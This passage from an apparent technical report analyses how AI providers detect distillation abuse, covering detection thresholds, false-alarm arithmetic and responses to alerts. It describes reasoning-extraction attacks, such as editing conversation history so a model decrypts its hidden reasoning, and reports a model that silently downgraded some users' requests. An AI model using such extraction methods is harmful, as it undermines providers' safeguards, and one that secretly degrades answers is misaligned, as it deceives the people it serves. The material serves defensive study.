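A provider with a contaminated baseline would first notice a flood of alerts about legitimate traffic. It would be better to read a sample of the reference prompts, or compare the baseline with an older one, than to raise the threshold, which would stop the alerts but also hide more of the abuse. If an account has been abusive from the start, its history is no use as a baseline.

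Updating the baseline regularly can let abusive traffic into it. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, a campaign that grew gradually during the weeks used for calibration cut one detector's detection rate from 95 percent to 12 percent. The paper recommends keeping frozen copies of old baselines beside the current one. Frozen baselines go out of date, so they are better for checking the current baseline than for raising alerts. In the same paper, thresholds set once, on early weeks, flagged 12 percent of later normal weeks instead of the intended 1 percent.

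### From public datasets to real traffic

Public datasets are a poor substitute for real API traffic. In thirteen of the fourteen pairs, the normal prompts came from a single dataset built for one kind of task. In the other pair, they came from medical chatbot conversations, which covered only one subject. Each test therefore compared an attack with unusually uniform traffic. The same attack might stand out less in a mixture of code, emails, translations and homework.

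The false positive rate of 0.3 percent also comes from windows drawn at random from the same dataset as the baseline. Those windows differ from the baseline only by chance, whereas next month's prompts may differ because of a new product, a school holiday or an election.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* applied the same kind of MMD test to one-week windows of real chatbot conversations. It set the threshold from past weeks to give a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, but the actual rate was 11.6 percent. To simulate a campaign, it then replaced 50 of each week's few hundred accounts with accounts that sent prompts from public training datasets. The test detected 60 percent of the campaigns that used maths problems, 32 percent of those that used programming tasks and 1 percent of those that used a broad mixture of instructions.

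These rates are far below the 100 percent that Liu, Guo and Dong measured at a 25 percent share, even though the abusive accounts were at least 14 percent of the total. They are lower partly because the paper counts a detection only if the same week raises no alert without the campaign. But MMD still detected only 58 percent of the maths campaigns when the threshold was chosen afterwards so that exactly 1 percent of normal weeks exceeded it. MMD was probably less sensitive on this traffic as well as harder to calibrate.

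Ordinary users also change their behaviour together. A homework deadline can bring hundreds of students to the same problem on the same evening. Drawing prompts at random from months of traffic breaks up such groups and makes normal weeks look more alike than they are, so the threshold comes out too low. The paper recommends scoring each past week as a whole against the weeks before it and setting the threshold from those scores.

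This makes the effective sample much smaller than the number of windows. One of the paper's detectors raised no false alarms in 960 windows, but the windows came from only 24 weeks. If the windows had been independent, the result would have ruled out a false positive rate above about 0.3 percent, but with 24 independent weeks, it rules out only rates above about 12 percent.

The paper's most robust detector looks for groups of accounts instead of testing all the traffic at once. It summarises how each account's prompts differ from the previous four weeks' traffic, then searches for accounts that differ in the same direction, regardless of the size of the difference. On 17 later weeks, it caught every campaign that used maths problems, with a false alarm rate of 1.9 percent. When abusive accounts made up 2.5 percent of the total or less, none of the paper's detectors combined good detection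 with few false alarms. A large provider would usually face a much smaller share.

### Choosing what to compare with

A customer who uses a model for one purpose will always look different from the provider's overall traffic. In the invented example, a customer who sends only code has an MMD² of 0.4, more than 100 times the value for a window with 5 percent chemistry questions. Comparing the email-sorting company's prompts with all traffic would trigger an alert in every window.

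The baseline should match the traffic in the window. Prompts from one account should be compared with that account's past traffic or with traffic from customers doing similar work, and prompts from the whole API with traffic from the whole API. Comparing an account with its own history would work well for detecting a stolen key if the new users ask about different subjects from the owner.

Even with a suitable baseline, the test detects a change of subject rather than copying. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* reports that one group detector caught 94 percent of campaigns that used maths questions written by people and 79 percent of those that used machine-generated ones, although only the machine-generated questions match the usual description of synthetic training prompts. A customer who launches a maths tutor might trigger the same alert.

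Liu, Guo and Dong's detector uses only the text of the prompts, so it can't use payment details, account age or timing. It also loses some sensitivity if an attacker chooses prompts that resemble normal ones, though in the study's one test of this, the attacker's copy of the model also became less accurate.

*Let Them Steal* (2026) adds information about time and keywords to a suspicion score for each session. In 500 simulated sessions of 50 medical questions each, the score wrongly passed a cut-off of 0.5 in 1.3 percent of cases. With a cut-off of 0.6, it raised no false alarms for any simulated type of heavy user. The type that came closest to the cut-off was a student asking questions rapidly before an exam, with a 95th-percentile score of 0.57. The margin is narrow, and real students may be less predictable than simulated ones.

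## How many false alarms a threshold produces

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of them abusive, and checks every account once a day. The rule has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. It flags 90 abusers and about 1,000 legitimate customers, so its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, is 90 ÷ 1,090, or about 8 percent.

The general formula is:

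precision = *pD* ÷ (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Here *p* is the share of accounts that are abusive (the base rate), *D* is the detection rate and *F* is the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Legitimate accounts flagged | Precision at 90% detection | Precision at 100% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% | 91% |

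Catching the last ten abusers hardly changes precision, but cutting the false positive rate to a tenth raises precision from 8 to 47 percent.

Precision also changes with the number of abusive accounts, even if the rule stays the same. If 3,500 of the accounts were abusive, about as many as Alibaba used on its busiest day, and the rule still caught 90 percent of them, precision would be 76 percent. Precision measured during a large campaign is therefore a poor estimate of precision in an ordinary month.

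### The base-rate fallacy

The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging how reliable a test for it is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to software that detects computer break-ins. The expanded 2000 article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses the example of a small site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 is evidence of a break-in.

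With a false positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2 percent of alarms at this site are real, even if the software catches every break-in. With a rate of one in 100,000, 66 percent are real, and that share falls only to 58 percent if the software catches 70 percent of break-ins. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such software more than missed attacks do.

Recent figures from security teams are no better. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large organisation where about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. Vermeer and van Eeten studied rules for detecting network intrusions and found that 1.2 percent of alerts merited closer investigation. Those alerts came from network traffic, so the percentage could be higher or lower for a rule applied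 to model requests.

Low precision is easier to tolerate when alerts are few. If a company applies the 0.1 percent rule to 20 keys and a thief steals one key every five years, the company runs 36,500 daily checks per theft and gets about 37 false alerts. The rule's precision is under 3 percent, but false alerts come only about once every seven weeks. Axelsson was less optimistic, and expected that a security officer who got mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, even with enough time to investigate each one.

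### Checking the same account many times

A false positive rate of 0.1 percent means something different for an hourly rule than for a daily one, because the hourly rule has 24 chances a day to flag each customer. If the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alert is:

1 − (1 − *F*)^(number of windows)

The next table assumes that the rule still catches 90 abusers a day.

| Windows per day | Chance that a legitimate account triggers an alert | Legitimate accounts flagged | Precision |
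|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 24 (hourly) | 2.4% | 23,700 | 0.4% |
| 288 (five-minute) | 25% | 250,000 | 0.04% |

To keep the daily chance at 0.1 percent, an hourly rule needs a false positive rate of about one in 24,000 per window, and a five-minute rule about one in 288,000. (The 0.3 percent in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* is also a rate per window, so it doesn't show how often one account would trigger an alert in a month.)

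Real windows aren't independent. An office that is unusually busy at 10 a.m. is probably still busy at 11, and overlapping windows count some of the same requests. The hourly rule still flags about 24,000 windows a day, but they belong to fewer accounts. If false alerts come in runs of six, they affect about 4,000 accounts, and an account's chance of being falsely flagged in a day is 0.4 percent instead of 2.4 percent.

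Lasting differences between customers matter even more over a long period. Suppose 1 percent of legitimate accounts are heavy users with a 10 percent chance of exceeding the threshold in any hour, and the others never exceed it. The average chance across all legitimate accounts is still 0.1 percent per one-hour window. In a day, the rule flags 92 percent of the heavy users, or 0.92 percent of all legitimate accounts. In a month, it flags practically every heavy user, so the total stops at 1 percent, whereas the formula for independent windows gives 51 percent. Each heavy user triggers 2.4 alerts a day on average.

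A provider can tell these cases apart by counting the distinct accounts flagged in a month as well as the alerts. The difference affects which remedies work. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies when few users are attackers, instead of acting on every signal. For example, a provider could act only on an account's second alert in a day. If hourly windows are independent, this would cut the legitimate accounts affected from 23,700 to about 270. If heavy users cause the alerts, it would cut them only from 9,200 to 7,100, because most heavy users trigger a second alert too.

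### Requiring two conditions at once

A rule can require both a high request count and unusual prompt diversity. If each condition flags 1 percent of legitimate accounts and the two are unrelated, both together flag 1 percent of 1 percent, or 0.01 percent. The correct calculation uses the overlap:

joint false positive rate = share with high volume × share of *those* accounts with unusual diversity

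The second factor is probably well above 1 percent. A connector sends more requests than a typical account, and its prompts are more varied. A company's nightly job also sends more requests, but its prompts are more repetitive. The distinct ratio falls as requests increase, which adds to the overlap. Measuring the ratio over a fixed number of requests avoids this effect, but connectors and nightly jobs still stand out.

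The table assumes that each condition alone catches 95 of the 100 abusers, and that meeting one condition doesn't change an abuser's chance of meeting the other.

| Rule | Legitimate accounts flagged | Abusers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High volume only | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| Unusual diversity only | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| Both, if unrelated | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| Both, if 10% of high-volume customers have unusual diversity | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
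| Both, if 50% do | 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |
| Either, with the 10% overlap | 19,000 | Nearly 100 | 0.5% |

If 10 percent of legitimate high-volume accounts also have unusual prompt diversity, requiring both conditions removes 90 percent of the false alerts that the volume threshold produces alone. The number left is still ten times what multiplying the two conditions' false-alarm rates would predict. A provider can estimate the overlap by reviewing a sample of high-volume accounts and checking what share of the legitimate ones have unusual prompt diversity.

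Requiring both conditions can reduce detection by far more than the five abusers lost in this example. Algaith, Elia and colleagues (2017), in *Diversity with Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested all 36 pairs of nine detector configurations on attacks against the databases of three web applications. Compared with using a single detector, requiring both detectors in a pair to raise an alarm increased the share of harmless traffic that was not flagged by about 10 percent on average, but cut detection by about 60 percent. Accepting an alarm from either detector had roughly the opposite effect.

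One of the nine configurations detected no attacks, so the two configurations in each of the eight pairs that included it never detected the same attack. This increased the average loss. The tests also used only 45 to 97 harmless actions per application, too few to measure false positive rates as low as those in the table.

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, calculated the same trade-off for two detectors whose errors are independent. One detects 72 percent of intrusions with 15 false alarms per 100,000 sessions, and the other detects 52 percent with 100 per 100,000. Raising an alarm only when both detectors flag a session catches 37 percent of intrusions, with 15 false alarms per 100 million sessions. Raising an alarm when either flags a session catches 87 percent, with 115 false alarms per 100,000.

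Whether to require both conditions or either one depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed intrusion is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, Ulvila and Gaffney find it better to respond to either detector at the base rate of their main example. For the conditions in the table above, requiring both is better at the same ratio. With a 10 percent overlap, the errors from "both" are as bad as about 5,900 false alarms a day, and those from "either" are as bad as 19,100, because each condition flags 10,000 customers by itself.

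### Deriving a threshold from costs

Three costs are enough for a simple calculation. The values here are invented:

- Missing an abusive account costs $2,000 a day.
- Reviewing an alert takes half an hour of an analyst's time, or $25.
- Wrongly flagging a customer does $15 of harm on average. Most customers never notice, but a few lose service.

Reviewing an alert is worthwhile if the chance that it concerns real abuse is above a break-even value:

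break-even chance = (review + harm to customer) ÷ (missed abuse + harm to customer)

This gives 40 ÷ 2,015, or about 2 percent. The provider should lower its threshold as long as at least 2 percent of the *extra* alerts are real. The precision of all alerts is the wrong figure to use because it includes the obvious cases that a higher threshold would also catch.

| Threshold | Legitimate accounts flagged | Abusers flagged | Share of extra alerts that are real | Total cost per day |
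|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | – | $200,000 |
| Very high | 20 | 50 | 71% | $102,050 |
| High | 100 | 70 | 20% | $65,750 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 90 | 2.2% | $62,250 |
| Low | 10,000 | 97 | 0.08% | $408,425 |

The medium threshold, which is the rule from the start of this section, costs the least even though its precision is only 8 percent. Raising the threshold would save $36,500 in false alerts and reviews but let through another $40,000 of abuse.

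The result is sensitive to the cost of missed abuse, which is often the hardest cost to estimate. If it is below $1,825 a day, the high threshold becomes cheaper than the medium one. For a stolen key that runs up $100,000 a day, the figure Truesec gives, the break-even chance is 0.04 percent, and even the low threshold is worthwhile. That loss appears on the victim's bill, but a provider has no comparable record of what it loses when a competitor uses its answers as training data. It therefore makes sense to set a separate threshold for each kind of abuse.

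Ulvila and Gaffney analysed a similar choice using data based on a 1998 test of intrusion detectors, in which 43 of 660,000 network sessions were attacks. With their cost ratio of 500, the best setting for one detector was its most sensitive, which caught 72 percent of attacks. They note that companies rarely share cost data and recommend that each organisation make its own estimates.

### Deriving a threshold from staff time

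A provider can instead choose a threshold based on how many alerts its staff can review. Five analysts who each work eight hours a day and spend half an hour on each alert can review 80 alerts a day. Only the very high threshold in the table stays within that limit, with 70 alerts a day. The medium threshold produces 1,090, which would take about 68 analysts to review.

The two methods therefore give different thresholds, and choosing the cheaper one without hiring more analysts would mean catching fewer abusers. If five analysts picked 80 of its 1,090 alerts at random, they would find about seven abusers. With the very high threshold they would find 50, assuming they judge every alert correctly. At the cheaper threshold, the uninvestigated rate, which Ndichu and colleagues define as the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, would be 93 percent.

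Lowering the threshold from very high to high requires six more analysts and saves about $36,000 a day after paying for their time. Lowering it again to medium requires another 57 analysts and saves only a further $3,500 a day. A provider with these costs should hire the first six, but should hire the other 57 only if it is very sure of its estimates.

The methods can also differ in the other direction. A team with time to review 10,000 alerts a day could review nearly all the alerts from the low threshold, but more than 99.9 percent of the extra alerts would be false.

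Software can do some of the reviewing. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent investigated security alerts from cloud systems. It recognised 461 of 475 real incidents and correctly dismissed 73.4 percent of 319 false alarms. The paper estimates that experienced human analysts under time pressure recognise 85 to 90 percent of real incidents and dismiss 70 to 80 percent of false alarms. If the agent did equally well on the medium threshold's 1,090 alerts, it would pass on about 87 abusers and 266 legitimate customers, still more than four times what five analysts can review. It might do worse, because it dismissed only 61 percent of the benchmark's false alarms about brute-force attacks (repeated attempts to guess a password), the category that most resembles a volume alert.

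Analysts who review alerts dismiss some real abuse along with the false alarms. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulated a system in which analysts correctly recognise 90 percent of attacks. When they reviewed every alert instead of 12 percent, the false alarm probability fell from 12.6 to 0.7 percent and the detection probability from 97.1 to 88.5 percent. These figures imply that analysts wrongly confirmed about 5 percent of the false alarms. At the same error rates, full review of the 1,090 alerts would confirm 81 abusers and 50 innocent customers, so about 62 percent of the confirmed cases would be real abuse.

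### Ranking alerts

The exact threshold matters less if analysts review alerts from most to least suspicious, because they stop when they run out of time. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight sets of security alerts in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* They scored each alert by its severity, the number of alerts on the same machine or address around the same time, the variety of rules that raised them, the rarity of that type of alert, and whether it recurred at regular intervals.

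The combined score ranked a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity alone and 50% for chance. Variety was the best single signal, at 87%. Rarity and irregular timing did no better than chance on their own.

The set with the lowest share of true alerts had 44 among 9,186. The top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of them, compared with an average of 28.6 when alerts were ranked by severity. An analyst would still have had to review about 919 alerts to find those 43, a precision of under 5 percent, because true alerts were so rare.

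The score also works best when it uses alerts from both before and after the one it ranks, which means waiting about half an hour for the one-hour window. That delay would be expensive in a wallet attack. With only earlier alerts, the average fell to 0.75, barely better than ranking by severity. Seven of the eight sets also came from test networks with simulated users.

A provider could similarly rank accounts by how many different rules each has triggered in the past hour or day, such as rules for request volume, prompt diversity and new network addresses. Heavy users who trigger several rules would also rank high, for the same reason that they meet both conditions of a combined rule.

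### How false alarms affect analysts

Axelsson assumed that people could tolerate at most one false alarm for every real one. He relied on research from power stations, paper mills and ships because nobody had tested this in computer security.

For *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), Layman and Roden recruited 52 volunteers at a university, mainly through computing courses and mailing lists. The participants played junior analysts who reviewed alarms about sign-ins to one account from two distant cities and decided whether to pass each alarm to a senior colleague. Each participant judged 50 alarms, of which either 25 or 43 were false, without being told the proportion or getting feedback. Layman and Roden excluded one person from the analysis for failing an attention check.

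| Result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| Real attacks passed on, median | 83% | 86% |
| Precision of alarms passed on, median | 80% | 33% |
| Decisions that were correct, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in detection was not. Layman and Roden interpret the precision result as showing that participants were more accurate when they saw fewer false alarms, but both groups made the same share of correct decisions. On average, the first group passed on 78 percent of real attacks and, judging by its overall accuracy, about 28 percent of false alarms. With 7 real attacks and 43 false alarms, the same error rates would give a precision of about 31 percent, close to what the second group achieved. The base rate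 therefore explains most of the drop in precision, and the participants' judgment may not have been any worse.

The extra time is stronger evidence of an effect on people. If analysts also needed 40 percent longer per alert when most alerts were false, the team that can review 80 alerts a day could review only 57. A threshold based on staff time should therefore be calculated from review times measured at a similar false alarm rate.

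Both groups saw a smaller share of false alerts than the medium threshold produces, which is 92 percent. Layman and Roden cite an earlier experiment with malicious emails, in which people missed more attacks as attacks became rarer. This effect appeared at a 99 percent false alarm rate. They cite another experiment in which people trained on alarms that were 52 percent real later detected more attacks, with fewer false alarms, than people trained on alarms that were 12 percent real. Analysts who rarely see real abuse may therefore be worse at recognising it.

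Newer work has added little experimental evidence. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners as future work. Uetz and colleagues measured how well their scores ranked alerts, but did not test whether analysts who used the ranking felt less tired or made better decisions.

Analysts may spend so long on false alarms partly because they fear missing a real attack. *Understanding decision making in security operations centres* reports a survey of 20 analysts and interviews with 21. They attributed most alarms to legitimate activity and found the work very stressful, because they had to investigate every alert or risk a reprimand for dismissing a real attack. One participant in the 86 percent group of Layman and Roden's experiment was similarly cautious and escalated many more alarms than seemed justified "so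 that a threat would not go unnoticed".

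## What to do after an alert, and how to treat legitimate heavy users

When abusers are rare, most alerts concern honest customers, and a few kinds of customer trigger many of these false alerts. A provider can prepare for these customers and choose a first response that does little harm if the alert is wrong.

### Honest customers who trigger alerts

| Customer | What looks suspicious | What an analyst can check |
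|---|---|---|
| Evaluation suite | Bursts of questions on many subjects, with every answer stored | Whether the same questions come back after each software change |
| Batch classification | Thousands of similar prompts at the same hour | Whether the answers are only a word or two long |
| Coding agent | Hundreds of calls an hour, sometimes overnight | Whether the calls belong to a few long sessions |
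| Reseller | Unrelated subjects under one account | Whether it has a contract and identifies its customers |
| Connector for a whole company | Enterprise volume on one credential | Whether the number of user identifiers fits the number of staff |

Evaluation suites are probably the hardest legitimate use to clear, because a collector of training data also sends varied questions automatically and keeps the answers. Suppose a team runs 500 questions on three models after every software change and makes ten changes a day. That is 15,000 requests a day, or 300,000 in a month of 20 working days, but only 500 different questions. A collector might want several answers to each question, but would probably not want 600. Counting distinct prompts over a month therefore helps to clear the team, even though each day's traffic looks suspicious.

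A provider can't establish from request totals that a reseller or a connector is legitimate. It needs to know about the people behind the service. A signed contract or a conversation with a named employee is better evidence than user identifiers, which a dishonest operator can invent.

### The accusation of November 2026

Cornelißen describes an unconfirmed case in which regression tests, which check that software still works after a change, may have led to an accusation of distillation. An anonymous Hacker News post of November 24 said that Anthropic had accused the poster's company of distillation and given it 24 hours to show otherwise. The poster said the company doesn't train models, and suspected the automated benchmarks it runs whenever it changes its AI settings.

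The poster didn't publish Anthropic's message or reply further, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by November 26. The post is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic made the accusation, and no evidence that a request count prompted it. Another user in the discussion said that Anthropic's system had flagged an agent for "reasoning extraction" during harmless work on tax forms, and that flag would have been based on content.

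Even if the case is invented, an honest company could face the same problem. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic's terms forbid customers from training models on Claude's answers without permission or building competing products, but not from testing their own applications. The two activities can produce similar traffic.

Cornelißen recommends logging the volume, purpose and originating program of all requests, and keeping the version history of the test code. Such records can show why a customer sent each request, but not what it did with the answers, so even an honest customer can't prove that no training took place. It would be fairer for the provider to name the keys, dates and requests in question and ask the customer to explain them than to demand such proof. A 24-hour deadline is also short for a customer that receives the message on a Friday evening.

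Cornelißen also advises companies to test a second provider before they need one, so that a suspension doesn't stop their product. Switching wouldn't settle the underlying dispute, because OpenAI's terms also forbid customers from using its models' output for competing models.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Most responses to an alert are easier to reverse than a suspension. The table lists six steps, from mildest to most severe, with the kind of evidence that would justify each.

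| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Log more detail | One count is above its threshold |
| Ask the customer | Volume and prompt diversity are both unusual, or volume stays high for days |
| Slow the account down | Usage jumps suddenly and the customer hasn't explained it |
| Verify identity | Other signs point to a false identity, such as a payment card shared with banned accounts |
| Human review | Several unrelated signs agree, or the provider is considering suspension |
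| Suspend | An analyst has checked specific evidence of abuse by this account |

Each step also has drawbacks. Questioning a customer who is abusing the API warns them, and they may move to another account before the provider has worked out which accounts belong together. Slowing an account only delays an overnight job but can break a live chatbot, so a cap somewhat above the account's usual rate is safer than one below it. An identity check doesn't show what the customer does with the answers. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* recommends stronger verification for account types that abusers often exploit, such as educational accounts.

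The earlier cost calculation extends to these steps. A more severe step is worthwhile if the chance of abuse is above:

break-even chance = extra harm ÷ (extra harm + extra abuse stopped)

"Extra" means compared with the next milder step in the table below. The dollar amounts are invented, and abuse again costs $2,000 a day.

| Step | Abuse stopped per day | Harm if the customer is honest | Break-even chance |
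|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | $200 | $5 | 2.4% |
| Slow down | $1,000 | $100 | 11% |
| Verify identity | $1,500 | $300 | 29% |
| Suspend | $2,000 | $20,000 | 98% |

With the medium threshold from the previous section, about 8 percent of alerts were real, which is enough to justify asking the customer a question but not slowing the account. With the very high threshold, 71 percent were real. That justifies an identity check, but automatic suspension would still do too much harm. Suspending all 70 accounts flagged at that threshold would stop $100,000 of abuse and do $400,000 of harm to the 20 honest customers among them. Having analysts review all 70 first would cost $1,750.

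Wallet attacks and stolen keys require a different order of steps, because the customer is the victim and the bill rises by the minute. A provider should slow down or disable the affected key at once and then contact the owner, who will usually prefer a short interruption to a $100,000 bill. Unlike a distiller, the owner can also be trusted to say whether the traffic is genuine.

### Exemptions and separate keys

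Customers who expect to exceed a threshold can tell the provider in advance. A useful notice includes the API key, the purpose, the models, the expected daily volume, the usual hours and a contact person. The provider can then exempt that key from the volume rule but still apply the other rules, such as alerts when the network address changes.

A collector can also describe a campaign as testing, so the provider has to compare the traffic with the declaration. A key declared for a fixed suite of 500 questions should produce about 500 distinct prompts. If it produces 40,000, the customer needs to explain the difference. A declaration is especially useful for a new account, which has no history to compare its traffic with.

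Every exemption needs its own ceiling, because otherwise a thief who steals the exempt key can send any number of requests without triggering the volume rule. It also needs an expiry date, because projects end and people forget about old keys. Together they limit how much abuse an exemption can hide:

hidden requests = (daily ceiling − customer's own daily use) × days until expiry

Suppose the company that sorts 3,000 emails a day gets a ceiling of 4,500 requests a day for 90 days. A thief with its API key could add 1,500 requests a day, or 135,000 in total, without exceeding the ceiling. If the company shut down its email product but left the key active, the thief could send 405,000. An honest company that grew by 5 percent a week would reach the ceiling after about eight weeks and have to ask for a higher one. The provider could then check whether the company's declaration is still accurate.

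Separate keys for testing make exemptions narrower, because the production key keeps its normal threshold. They also let a provider disable one key instead of suspending the whole account. If disabling a test key does $200 of harm instead of $20,000 and stops the same $2,000 of abuse a day, it becomes the best response in the cost table once the chance of abuse passes about 10 percent.

### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

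In October 2026 Anthropic described defences to protect Claude's hidden reasoning. They depend mostly on what customers ask for and how they use the API, and much less on how many requests they send. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, gives Anthropic's evidence of why distillers want this reasoning. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 percent.

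The API returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks, which a customer's program sends back with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers could edit the earlier conversation so that Claude decrypted its reasoning and printed it. The API now returns an error if the text before a block has changed. This also affects legitimate programs that shorten long conversations or change an agent's tools partway through. Their developers can choose to have the API drop the reasoning instead and list the blocks it dropped, but the programs may then use many more tokens.

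Anthropic first applied this restriction to API accounts created on or after August 31, because it saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. It later extended it to all API accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. Starting with new accounts gave established customers more time to update their software.

Anthropic also uses classifiers to block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a stated false positive rate below 0.1 percent. These classifiers judge the content of a request, not the account's request rate, so a single request can trigger a block and heavy ordinary use need not. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists common triggers, including a scratchpad that the model must fill in before answering, a "reasoning" field in structured output, and a request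 for verbatim reasoning. The 0.1 percent figure therefore does not measure how often a request-count threshold flags honest customers.

Even that low rate could regularly interrupt heavy users. If it applies to each request, the email company could lose up to three requests a day, and a coding session of 82 calls could have up to an 8 percent chance of at least one block. Real errors probably cluster, because a program might send the wording that triggers a block with every request. Anthropic warns that this wording can be in a system prompt or a tool description.

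Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning face tighter usage limits and possible bans. This part of the system counts suspicious attempts, which should be much rarer than requests among honest customers. However, a program could still look persistent if its system prompt contains a phrase that happens to trigger blocking. The email company might produce 3,000 blocked requests in a day without anyone intending to extract anything. An analyst could check whether the blocked requests all contain the same phrase, which suggests a template, or whether the wording keeps changing, which suggests probing. Anthropic advises customers to reword the prompt and, if that fails, to contact support with the request's ID.

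On September 24, Anthropic resumed charging for some requests that it blocks before Claude produces any output. The charge applies to three categories in which Anthropic measures few false positives: reasoning extraction, biology, and help with developing competing AI models. The charge is meant to make repeated attempts expensive, but Anthropic bills a blocked request mainly for its input, so the cost depends on the length of the prompt.

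With the price weights used earlier, a blocked coding call with the median amount of input would cost about 92 percent as much as a successful one, because nearly all the cost is in the resent conversation. A collector who sends a 400-token prompt and wants a 4,000-token answer would pay only about 2 percent of the usual price for a block. In this example, the charge would hardly deter the collector, while an honest programmer would pay almost full price without getting an answer. Blocked requests also count towards rate limits, and an automatic retry on another model adds a second attempt. A rule that counts attempts should exclude these retries, because otherwise a customer with many false blocks could appear to have doubled its traffic.

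Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, often less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Radar Digital. Banning an account that quickly leaves no time to ask the customer for an explanation, so it is reasonable only when the evidence is much stronger than a high request count.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that distillers now harvest around 90 to 99 percent less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Because the reduction is in reasoning tokens, a distiller who trains only on final answers may be barely affected.

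The figure is Anthropic's own estimate and excludes any extraction that Anthropic fails to recognise. Radar Digital adds that Anthropic hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around all the defences together, and doesn't know how long the reduction will last. The published results don't separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the bans or the restrictions on editing.

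Distillers are paying customers, so blocking them costs money. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens of traffic and wants other providers to adopt similar defences. Otherwise distillers can move to a less strict provider.

### Silent and visible measures

Most of these defences are visible to customers. A blocked request returns a refusal, usually with the category that triggered it, and an edited conversation returns an error. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers to reduce what they gain from their campaigns. These alterations would be much harder to notice.

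The main argument for altering responses silently is that a visible block prompts a distiller to go elsewhere. The agencies say the accused Chinese companies use software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. A distiller who doesn't notice a change may keep paying for poor training data instead of opening new accounts. But the agencies also say these companies have sophisticated systems for evaluating response quality and detecting countermeasures. The best-equipped distillers may therefore notice the alteration, while honest customers may miss it because they have no reason to test for it.

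Anthropic tried a silent measure in June 2026, though not in response to suspected distillation or heavy use. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, according to the safety document for Claude Fable 5, the model would silently downgrade some requests related to advanced AI development. These safeguards covered people who used Claude to help develop other AI models, for instance by writing code.

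After protests from researchers, Anthropic made the safeguards visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation of why it had hidden them. Anthropic said that people can probe visible safeguards for weaknesses, so making them robust takes time. It could target invisible ones more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner. The company called the decision to hide them "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason.

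Anthropic apologised for the secrecy but kept the restriction, citing its terms of service and national security. Willison would have preferred it to drop that category of refusals. The apology concerned AI development, so it doesn't show that Anthropic rejects altered responses to distillers, but Anthropic's reasoning about what customers should be able to see applies to both cases.

Silent measures particularly harm evaluation suites. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of a suite's questions correctly, but the provider secretly alters a fifth of the responses and only half of the altered responses are correct. The score falls to 82 percent, and the team may spend days looking for a fault in its own software. If the provider reports each change of model, the team can leave out the affected questions. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI),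 already records such changes for each test item, but only if the provider discloses them.

Secrecy also makes false positives harder to measure. Customers who are refused can complain, which helps the provider find its mistakes, but those who get a slightly worse answer may blame the model or never notice. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a silent safeguard rarely affects honest people.

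If a provider automatically altered responses whenever an account crossed the medium threshold, the policy would affect about eleven honest customers for every abuser. Silent alteration should require at least as much evidence as suspension, including a human review, because customers can't appeal a change they don't know about. A provider can keep its thresholds and detection methods secret and still tell customers when it has blocked or downgraded a request. If Anthropic's estimate is right, its October results suggest that visible measures can greatly reduce the extraction of reasoning, which weakens the case for altering answers in secret.

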